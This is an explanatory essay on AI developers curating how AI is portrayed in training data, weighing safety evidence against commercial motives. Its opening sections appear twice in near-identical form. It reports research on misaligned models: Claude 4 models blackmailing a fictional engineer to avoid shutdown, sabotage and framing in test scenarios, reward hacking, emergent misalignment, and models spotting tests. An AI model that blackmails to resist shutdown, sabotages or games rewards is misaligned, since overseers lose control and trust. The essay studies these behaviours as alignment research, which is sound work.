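# How to tell safety motives from commercial ones when developers curate how AI is portrayed in training data

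## How developers change the portrayal of AI in training data

Large language models learn from text, and some of that text is about AI. It includes news reports, product reviews, novels in which a ship's computer turns on the crew, and research papers on how a machine might deceive its makers. Portrayal curation means choosing, adding, removing or reweighting the training text that describes AI systems. Developers who do this cite safety as their reason, because they expect a model trained on better examples of AI conduct to behave better. The same change may also produce a model that speaks well of AI and is easier to sell, so outsiders have grounds to ask which result the developers wanted.

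### Where text about AI enters

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and by far the longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in general text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. If that text is the opening of a story about a murderous computer, the model will probably continue the story with more murders.

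Midtraining is a short, late stage of training in which the model still predicts ordinary documents, but the developer has picked them for quality, length or subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, then 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Researchers still debate whether midtraining is a separate stage, and the amount of text varies a lot. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) use the term for inserting anywhere from a million to a billion tokens after pretraining.

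Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations (Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million) and then push it toward the answers they prefer, often by rewarding those answers.

Pretraining data taken from the web includes text about AI even if developers don't add any. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to find discussion of AI in their pretraining data, and it flagged 9.3 percent of the text. The list also caught neutral discussion, so this figure overstates how much of the text portrays AI as sinister, but it suggests that discussion of AI makes up more than a negligible share. Post-training data also portrays AI, because one of the two speakers in every sample conversation is an AI.

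*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the AI characters in pretraining text, including those in novels, are among the characters post-training has to work with, and so may affect how the Assistant turns out. Anthropic's plain-language version of the argument names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of the baggage that comes with being an AI, and suggests that developers write better role models.

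### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI systems behaving badly.

Tice and colleagues take the name from Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) argued that a powerful model that learns to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted laboratories to test this first and, if the tests supported it, to act quickly by filtering out pessimistic material or giving more weight to optimistic material. After a commenter worried that people would use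 the essay to attack pessimists, he added a note that developers should intervene in AI training, not in human conversation.

Tice and colleagues credit essays by the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) as forerunners of the idea. Nostalgebraist argued that the helpful assistant is itself a fictional character, put together from earlier writing about AI. The technical method also has a precedent in 2023 work by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who built human preferences into pretraining rather than leaving them all to post-training.

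The proposed mechanism has two parts. The first is out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up a plain statement in training and acts on it in an unrelated setting. For example, a model whose training text often mentions that a certain firm's chatbot answers in rhyme may start to rhyme when a prompt tells it that it is that chatbot, even if it was never trained on examples of the chatbot's rhymes. The worry is that statements such as "AI systems resist shutdown" could affect a model's behavior in the same way.

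The other part concerns gaps in post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The team at Anthropic considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded something close to blackmail, or whether training meant to make the model more capable had caused the behaviour as a side effect. They came to favour a third explanation, that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't cover a model acting on its own with tools, so in that unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what pretraining had made likely. The prompt looked like the start of a dramatic story, and the model continued it the way such stories tend to go.

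Science fiction in the training data is a plausible cause of the misbehavior, but Kutasov and colleagues work for the company whose model misbehaved, and blaming science fiction is more comfortable for a developer than blaming its own rewards. They did run experiments to tell the explanations apart. Turner himself, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical". Controlled experiments now give it real support in small models but much shakier support in larger ones.

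### Ways to change the portrayal

The most obvious remedy is filtering, which means removing one kind of text from the training data. Tice and colleagues did it with a blocklist in two steps. One step caught general discussion of AI, and the other caught intelligent non-human characters in a negative light. They then filled the holes by repeating documents that had passed, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. A filter of this kind would drop a passage like the following (this example and the ones below it are invented):

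> The station's computer had seen the shutdown order an hour before the crew did. By the time Ilse reached the airlock, it would not open.

Critics of filtering argue that a model that has never seen writing on AI risk would be a poor adviser on the subject and a poor research assistant for the people who work on it. Tice and colleagues add that such a model may not know the considerations that come up when an AI could do harm. They would still consider filtering out narrow topics, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

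Upsampling goes the other way. A developer raises the share of one kind of text, often by having another model generate more of it. Tice and colleagues began with 2,671 test questions, each of which puts an AI in a situation where misconduct would pay, and generated thousands of documents around every question. Some documents showed the AI choosing well and others, for a comparison model, showed it choosing badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film synopses, and each included the AI's reason for passing up the alternative. In each of the two models the added documents came to about 1 percent of the training tokens. A news item in this style might run:

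> Auditors at the hospital found that the scheduling system could have edited its own error log. It had left the log alone and reported the weakness to the night supervisor, because a log it could alter would be no use to the people checking it.

Fiction can serve as one more format in such a mixture, or a developer can use it alone. Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the description. A later batch of about 12,000 stories dealt with something closer to mental health. The AI characters in it set boundaries, take criticism without collapsing and stay calm in hard conversations, and the narrator describes what goes on inside them while they do. Few developers would think of this as safety data at first glance. The team's reasoning is that a story can show why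 a character acts as it does, where a sample conversation mostly shows the act. A story of this type, much shortened:

> "You've been wrong twice today," said the harbourmaster. Wren went back over both mistakes. The second stung, and Wren noticed the wish to explain it away. "I have," it said. "Here is what I'd check before you trust the third."

Then there are documents about the developer's own model. Anthropic has written a long statement of the character and values that it wants Claude to have, and in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* the company says the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Training on that one text over and over would mostly teach a model to recite it. So Kutasov and colleagues generate a whole imaginary literature around it. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts,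 and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites the drafts. The instructions ask for a range of tones, including documents that are critical of the constitution or neutral about it, but they forbid any example in which Claude itself acts against it. One of these documents, for an imaginary assistant called Marlow, could read:

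> My students always ask why Marlow admits when it doesn't know something. Its charter explains that a confident guess can do a person more harm than an honest "I'm not sure". Half the class found this persuasive, and the other half thought it would get annoying.

Researchers call this technique synthetic document fine-tuning. It trains a model further on machine-written articles, stories and similar documents rather than on chats. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) applies it between pretraining and the later training on sample conversations. They think sample conversations rarely make clear which principle lies behind them, and that documents explaining the principle can make it clear in advance. The technique can also teach values unrelated to safety or AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses it to teach compassion for animals, and a developer could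 use it just as well to instil brand loyalty.

What I have quoted so far would all count as benevolent-AI text, apart from the airlock, with Marlow a mild case.

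## How developers change the portrayal of AI in training data

Large language models learn from text, some of which is about artificial intelligence, including news reports, product reviews, novels in which a ship's computer turns on the crew, and research papers on how a machine might deceive its makers. Portrayal curation means choosing, adding, removing or reweighting the training text that describes AI systems. Developers who do this say it is for safety, because they expect a model trained on better examples of AI conduct to behave better. The same change may also give them a model that speaks well of AI and is easier to sell, so outsiders have reason to ask whether the motive was safety or sales.

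### Where text about AI enters

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in general text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the opening of a story about a murderous computer, it will probably write more of the story with the computer still killing people.

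Midtraining is a short late stage in which the model still predicts ordinary documents, but ones the developer has selected for quality, length or subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, then 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Researchers still debate whether midtraining is a separate stage, and the amount of text varies a lot. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, use the term for inserting anywhere from a million to a billion tokens after pretraining.

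Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations (Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million) and then push it toward the answers they prefer, often by rewarding those answers.

Developers don't have to add text about AI to pretraining data, because it arrives with the rest of the web. When Tice and colleagues ran a blocklist over their data to catch discussion of AI, it flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text. That figure overstates how much of the text portrays AI as sinister, since the list also caught neutral discussion, but the amount of text about AI is clearly not negligible. AI also appears throughout post-training data, because one of the two speakers in every sample conversation is an AI.

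In *The Persona Selection Model*, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). If they are right, the AI characters in pretraining text, including those in novels, are among those post-training has to work with. In a plain-language version of the argument, Anthropic names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as examples of the baggage that comes with being an AI, and suggests that developers design better role models.

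### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model behaves badly partly because its training text describes AI systems behaving badly.

Tice and colleagues take the name from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes online as TurnTrout. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted laboratories to test this first and, if the tests confirmed it, to act quickly by filtering out pessimistic material or giving more weight to optimistic material. When a commenter worried that readers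 would take the essay as a case against writing about AI risk, TurnTrout added a note saying that developers should intervene on AI training and leave human conversation alone.

Tice and colleagues credit essays by the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) as forerunners of the idea. Nostalgebraist argued that the helpful assistant is a fictional character that draws on earlier writing about AI. There was also a technical precedent in 2023, when Tomek Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining, while most developers left them to post-training.

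One of the two parts of the proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up a plain statement in training and acts on it in an unrelated setting. For example, if a model's training text often mentions that a certain firm's chatbot answers in rhyme, the model may start to rhyme when told that it is that chatbot, even without examples of such answers in its training. The worry is that statements like "AI systems resist shutdown" could affect a model's behavior in the same way.

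The other part concerns gaps in post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test scenario in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. The team, most of it at Anthropic, considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded something close to blackmail, or whether the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make the model more capable. They came to favour a third explanation. Safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so it didn't cover a model acting on its own with tools, and in that unfamiliar situation the model fell back on behaviour that pretraining had made likely. The prompt looked like the start of a dramatic story, and the model continued it the way such stories tend to go.

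Blaming science fiction is more comfortable for a developer than blaming the rewards it used in training. But this account also faults the company's safety training, and the team ran experiments to tell the explanations apart. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical". Controlled experiments now support it better in small models than in large ones.

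### Ways to change the portrayal

The most obvious remedy is filtering, which means removing one kind of text from the training data. Tice and colleagues did it with a blocklist in two steps. One step caught general discussion of AI, and the other caught intelligent non-human characters in a negative light. They then filled the holes by repeating documents that had passed, so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. A filter of this kind would drop a passage like the following (this example and the ones after it are invented):

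> The station's computer had seen the shutdown order an hour before the crew did. By the time Ilse reached the airlock, it would not open.

Critics of filtering point out that a model trained without writing on AI risk would give poor advice about it. Tice and colleagues add that such a model would have seen almost no examples, good or bad, of an AI in a high-stakes situation. They would still consider filtering out narrow topics, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

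Upsampling goes the other way. A developer raises the share of one kind of text, often by having another model generate more of it. Tice and colleagues began with 2,671 test questions, each of which puts an AI in a situation where misconduct would pay, and generated thousands of documents around every question. Some showed the AI choosing well. Others, for a comparison model, showed it choosing badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, passages of science fiction and film synopses, and each included the AI's reason for passing up the alternative. They came to about 1 percent of the training tokens. A news item in this style might run:

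> Auditors at the hospital found that the scheduling system could have edited the log of its own errors. It had left the log alone and reported the weakness to the night supervisor, because a record it could alter would be no use to the people checking it.

Fiction can be one more format in such a mixture, or a developer can use it alone. Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and prompted it to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to the description. A later batch of about 12,000 stories dealt with something closer to mental health. The AI characters set boundaries, take criticism without collapsing and stay calm in hard conversations, and the narrator describes what goes on inside them while they do. This looks little like safety data at first glance. The team's reasoning is that a story can show why a character acts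 as it does, where a sample conversation mostly shows the act. A fragment of such a story:

> "You've been wrong twice today," said the harbourmaster. Wren went back over both mistakes. The second stung, and Wren noticed the wish to explain it away. "I have," it said. "Here is what I'd check before you trust the third."

Then there are documents about the developer's own model. Anthropic has written a long statement of the character and values that it wants Claude to have, and in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* the company says that this text plays a crucial role in training. Kutasov and colleagues generate a whole imaginary literature around it. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes. It then drafts documents of each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude rewrites the drafts. The team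 asks for a range of tones, including documents that are critical of the constitution or neutral about it, but rules out any example in which Claude itself acts against it. One of these documents, for an imaginary assistant called Marlow, could read:

> My students always ask why Marlow admits when it doesn't know something. The reason in its charter is that a confident guess can harm a person more than an honest "I'm not sure". Half the class found this persuasive, and the other half thought the admissions would get annoying.

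In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers train a model further on machine-written articles, stories and similar documents rather than on chats. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, place this step between pretraining and the later training on sample conversations. They reason that sample conversations rarely make clear which principle lies behind them, and that documents explaining the principle beforehand can make it clear. The technique can also be used for purposes unrelated to safety, or even to AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies it to compassion for animals, and a developer could presumably use it to instil brand loyalty.

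The hospital scheduler, Wren and Marlow all belong to benevolent-AI text, meaning text in which AI systems act well. It is a loose category. The scheduler passes up a chance to hide its mistakes, and the passage gives its reason. A developer could as easily generate this:

> Everyone at the clinic loves the new assistant. It's quick, it's friendly, and nobody can remember how they managed without it.

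The AI in this passage has no temptation to resist, but a developer who added a million passages like it could truthfully announce that they had added positive stories about AI.

### Who reports doing it

Much of the public case for the practice comes from outside the large companies. *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper by the Cambridge group Geodesic Research with co-authors from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recommends that developers consider alignment as well as capability during pretraining. Tice and colleagues released the paper's models and data so that others could check the work. Advocates on LessWrong, an AI discussion forum, go further. Some want laboratories to generate millions of stories about AIs that help and protect people, and to filter or downweight the hostile ones, because they think this would cost little and could only improve the odds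 of a good outcome.

Anthropic has disclosed more than the other companies. Kutasov and colleagues report that it applied the techniques in their post, including the constitution documents and the stories, to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. They print many of the prompts used to generate the text. Most of their token counts come from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the amounts used to train released models may differ.

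WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that an outside researcher, Richard Weiss, got several copies of Claude to reproduce a text of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and cross-checked their outputs. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was genuine. In it, Anthropic acknowledges the awkwardness of building a potentially dangerous technology while needing revenue to survive.

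System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, are a natural place to look for changes to how AI is portrayed in training data, but they can contain little detail. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in which Anthropic lists public web text, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that the company generated. He reasonably calls this description vague, since readers can't tell from it whether the generated data included any stories about well-behaved robots.

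In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), a team that included Korbak trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the Geodesic documents and found little lasting benefit. The researchers say they remain excited about other versions of the idea. They don't claim that any released OpenAI model was trained this way.

No comparable disclosure by Google, Meta or xAI has surfaced. Turner works for Google DeepMind, but an employee's essay is not a company's account of how it trains its products. Silence is weak evidence that a company doesn't curate portrayals of AI, since it could do so without mentioning it. Baines and colleagues warn that their recipe rests on public knowledge and may not match what the leading companies do, and they ask those companies for more transparency.

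Suppose a developer's next system card adds one sentence saying that the training data included documents about AI systems behaving well, for safety reasons. Even if the sentence is true and there is a respectable hypothesis behind it, the typical reader has very little evidence about why the developer included those documents.

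## What the safety evidence supports, and for which texts

A developer who adds documents about well-behaved AI to training data and cites safety is claiming that those documents make the model safer. Researchers have tested this claim on several kinds of document, and the results depend heavily on the kind. Documents in which an AI reasons its way past a temptation have done well in some experiments, but novels in which an AI is simply a pleasant companion did badly.

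### A controlled test in small models

Tice and colleagues have the best-controlled evidence, because they trained models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model cost about $35,000 to train and had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by commercial standards. One model trained on ordinary web text and another on the filtered version. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, with one model getting documents that showed AI systems behaving badly and the other getting documents that showed them behaving well.

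The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. The bad option would always help an AI pursue almost any aim, for instance by keeping it running. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad option, so random guessing would score about 50 percent.

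The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions that came from essays and podcasts. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503, which came from the textbook, to test whether the lesson carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last column is for the finished assistants, which had been post-trained and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

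| Text about AI in training | Essay questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Essay questions, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good-AI documents added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions is impressive, since none of the documents covered those scenarios. But the textbook questions are fairly similar to the essay questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and about the same concerns. All the models had also been trained on multiple-choice questions in midtraining.

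The evidence that negative portrayals of AI make models behave worse is more mixed. Filtering helped, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI does some harm. But adding many more documents about AI behaving badly raised bad choices by only 6 points on the essay questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Timing made a big difference. When the researchers added these documents only in a final 1 percent of base-model training, the model made the bad choice almost three quarters of the time.

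Good-AI documents also work when they are added late. Training on 500 million tokens of them in the same final stretch cut the base model's rate of bad choices to about 1 percent. Post-training then raised the rate to 15 percent (without the instruction to be harmless), close to the 13 percent for the model trained on such documents from the start. So a developer could train an existing model on these documents instead of paying for a new pretraining run.

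The benefit also lasted. To test whether a benign later update would undo it, the researchers trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of coding and multiple-choice material, and the rates stayed about the same.

The last column shows a surprising result. After post-training, the model trained with bad-AI documents throughout made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text, 21 percent against 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of misconduct can more easily learn to avoid it. But when the bad-AI documents came late in training, the post-trained model did worse than the one trained on ordinary text.

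The researchers also gave three public models of similar size the same questions, with the same instruction to be harmless. OLMo 2 made the bad choice 8 percent of the time, OLMo 3 13 percent and Llama 2 19 percent. None had trained on the good-AI documents. So the 34 percent baseline is high, and the 9 percent achieved with the good-AI documents is roughly what a good ordinary training recipe achieves without them. The researchers say their own post-training safety data mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, and didn't target deception or power-seeking, which may explain some of the high baseline.

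The assistants trained with good-AI documents were modestly less capable, averaging 45 to 47 percent across seven standard benchmarks, against 49 percent for the one trained with ordinary text. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66 to 55 in the worst case. The researchers did only one training run of each kind, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was chance. Combining filtering with good-AI documents cut the base model's bad choices from 9 percent to 4, but the advantage over good-AI documents alone largely disappeared after post-training.

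The biggest limitation is that the test measures only an inclination, as the researchers acknowledge. A model of this size can't carry out a long task with tools, so they gave it questions about difficult situations and measured which of two options it picked. A model that picks the decent option in a question about sabotage might still commit sabotage in the middle of a task.

### The kind companions

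An appendix to the same paper matters more for the question of motive than the main result does. In it, Tice and colleagues tested two kinds of fiction to see whether other sorts of positive text would work as well.

One set of texts consisted of public-domain novels with a kind AI written into the plot. The version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, has a happy and steadfast AI companion. There were 5,219 of these texts, totaling 881 million tokens, or about 170,000 each. The other set had 28,872 stories, averaging about 12,000 tokens, about a virtuous character with a made-up label whose conduct followed a list of principles.

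The novels and the stories about a made-up character both did much worse than the documents about high-stakes choices. The character stories did better than the novels in one respect. When the researchers told the model that it was the character, it made fewer bad choices than a model trained on ordinary web text. That baseline is easy to beat, however, because the researchers added the stories to filtered training data, and filtering alone lowers the rate of bad choices.

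The researchers suspect that the successful documents may have worked mainly because they closely resembled the test questions, which the fiction did not. Another explanation they offer is density. The successful documents averaged about 740 tokens, nearly all of it about what an AI did and why, whereas most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and the AI often isn't the main character. It's also possible that a model this small can't generalize from an AI being pleasant on a raft to an AI refusing to deceive its developers.

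The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the stories differed from the successful documents in length, subject, stakes and source all at once. The researchers say a fairer comparison would generate the stories from the same material. The results don't show that fiction itself fails, since the successful mixture included passages of science fiction and film synopses. The problem was what the AI characters had to do, since an AI companion who is cheerful for 170,000 tokens may never face a decision in which behaving badly would benefit it.

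### Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Kutasov and colleagues gave much more capable models a harder test. They gave Claude a goal and access to tools in fictional workplaces where it could reach the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. Researchers call this kind of scenario a honeypot.

The team's diagnosis is that Claude fell back on pretraining where safety training had left a gap. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. This fits the diagnosis, since good behaviour that safety training had attached to Claude might not carry over to an AI with another name. The team also trained a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, and found that misconduct went down. They read this as a sign that the rewards weren't the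 original cause. This evidence is less convincing because they used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so the experiment can't rule out that rewards for coding or other tasks had taught Claude bad habits.

To test the story explanation, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that lives up to Anthropic's constitution, then on ordinary chat. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or built to resemble the honeypots. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories. But the comparison didn't include a model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI characters.

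The best-known figure from this work, a fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, comes from a combination of documents discussing the constitution and fictional stories, so it can't be credited to the stories alone. The closest thing to a separate figure for fiction comes from adding roughly 12,000 "mental health" stories to the earlier documents, which cut blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. That is a sizeable gain from about 30 million tokens, and many of the stories were just about a difficult conversation with a user.

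The project's most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no fiction about admirable machines. The team first trained Claude on tens of millions of tokens of honeypots very like the test, keeping only the examples in which it behaved well. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they changed the examples so that Claude also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3 percent, and with more data to about 1. The advice conversations worked equally well with only 3 million tokens, though they were quite different from the test.

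The quality of the reasoning mattered most in the advice data. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

The team's experience with honeypots is also a reason to be careful with the results from small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test and scored near zero on it, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore score well on a test that resembles its training data and still misbehave elsewhere, and the good-AI documents used to train the small models covered the same scenarios as the essay questions.

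Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what makes the stories work. They believe the focus on psychological health is important, but add that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. This uncertainty makes it harder for outsiders to judge a developer's motives. If any such stories would work, a developer could generate flattering ones and cite a safety benefit.

### Why the two results on fiction differ

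The two teams' findings seem to conflict, but there are several ways both could be right. In the small models, stories about good AIs were a poor substitute for documents about hard choices, while at Anthropic such stories reduced blackmail.

The most mundane explanation for the two studies' different results is that they compared fiction with different things. Tice and colleagues compared their stories with documents built around the test questions, which is a very demanding comparison. Kutasov and colleagues compared their first stories with no added text. Fiction could easily be better than no added text and worse than purpose-built documents.

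The stories also differed greatly in length and focus. Anthropic's mental health stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, and their narration focuses on how the AI character makes decisions. A rewritten novel is nearly seventy times as long and has an AI somewhere in it. Claude is also far larger than any model the small-model team could train, so it may learn more from a story with no obvious bearing on the test.

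*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) reports a direct test of how stories change an assistant, using only short stories about human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1 percent of the time.

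The team then tested which characters influence the assistant most. They wrote stories in which helpful people had one odd habit and dismissive people had another. After training, the assistant tended to pick up the habit of the helpful people, who were more like it. The effect reversed when the researchers instructed the model to play an unhelpful character. The team suggests that good conduct in a story may have less influence when the character doesn't much resemble the assistant.

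This could explain some of the difference. Anthropic's characters, like Claude, spend much of their time answering people who want something from them, while Huck's companion on the river has a different role. But the models in *Story Imprinting* trained on stories at the end of the process, mostly as replies to a user's request for a story, which probably gives the stories much more influence than they would have in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* found that short fiction can teach a specific trait if the stories show it, but did not test whether a generally kind character makes a model safer.

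### Larger models and harder tests

OpenAI researchers made the most direct attempt to repeat the small-model result on something like a commercial system. They used a model about the size of o4-mini and 340 million tokens of the same documents, training one version on the good-AI documents, another on the bad-AI documents and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which rewards correct answers in areas like mathematics and code. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect of the documents.

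On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three scored well. That order did not hold in open-ended chat tests. There, the models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as the model trained on neither, but in most tests it made no difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. The model trained on bad-AI documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being, while the one trained on good-AI documents did better on blackmail. In tests where the models acted on their own, such as programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three were about equal on average.

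The OpenAI team tentatively suggests that both sets of documents make AI misconduct a prominent subject, and that this helps the model learn good behaviour from later training. The odd result in the small models, where bad-AI documents throughout training led to a better assistant, fits this explanation. If it is right, the benefit comes more from frank discussion of what an AI could do wrong than from the goodness of the AI characters. That would be a reason against filtering out all the dark material, and there would be no reason to expect much from cheerful stories without any wrongdoing.

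The team tested one recipe on one model, and they list other things to try, including documents about a model's own rules. They also point out that such documents might improve scores by making a model better at noticing when it is being tested.

Baines and colleagues tested documents about rules on models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair allocation, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In later tests, where the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

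Then they changed 164 of the samples, 2 percent, to favour the cheap crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, though in conversation it still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Commercial post-training surely includes plenty of examples that reward something other than the developer's stated principles, so this result is a serious worry for anyone who relies on documents alone.

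The team also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the sample decisions to see whether the documents could fill the gap. The largest model followed those clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for one that had never seen the charter. In a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The documents helped less when they described the clauses without giving examples of an AI applying them, so worked examples seem to help more than descriptions, as they did in the small models. Most conditions had only one training run, and a game about ships leaves out much of what matters in real deployments, but the drop from 90 to 13 is far too large to attribute to noise.

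The documents have so far given no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad behaviour, such as cheating on programming tasks, can become worse in general. Tice and colleagues tested whether their good-AI documents would prevent it and got a negative result. The full title of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same for synthetic document fine-tuning when the misalignment starts with reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack.

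### How much pretraining matters

Some people doubt that text about AI has much influence on finished models. AI Futures Project takes this view in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a reply to critics who feared that the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which an AI system comes to pursue its own ends, would teach future models to do the same. The small-model team used that scenario as a source for its test questions, including the one about designing a successor.

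The group thinks pretraining is a minority influence on a model's values. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. It even seems to share its makers' interest in animal rights, an interest that most people who write on the internet don't have. Its unintended habits, such as flattery, usually come from what post-training happened to reward. The group also expects post-training to use a growing share of the computing that goes into a model and to become more influential.

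They discuss a 2025 Anthropic experiment that might seem to refute them. Training Claude on documents claiming that it constantly reward hacks made it more likely to do so. Later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced this tendency, apart from a slight, unexplained increase in one condition. They add that the researchers gave Claude these documents in a concentrated dose, whereas the average story about an evil robot is one document among an enormous number.

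Their choice of Claude 4 as a well-behaved model is unfortunate, because a model of that generation blackmailed a fictional engineer. Claude 4 was a helpful assistant in chat, where Anthropic had trained it heavily, but the blackmail occurred in a situation that its safety training had barely covered. So pretraining could have a minor influence on most of what a model does and a major one in the rare, unfamiliar situations that safety researchers worry about.

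The other reply is that the effects of documents survive later training, at least sometimes. They survived post-training in the small models. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution documents and then put them through reinforcement learning, and these models kept their advantage throughout.

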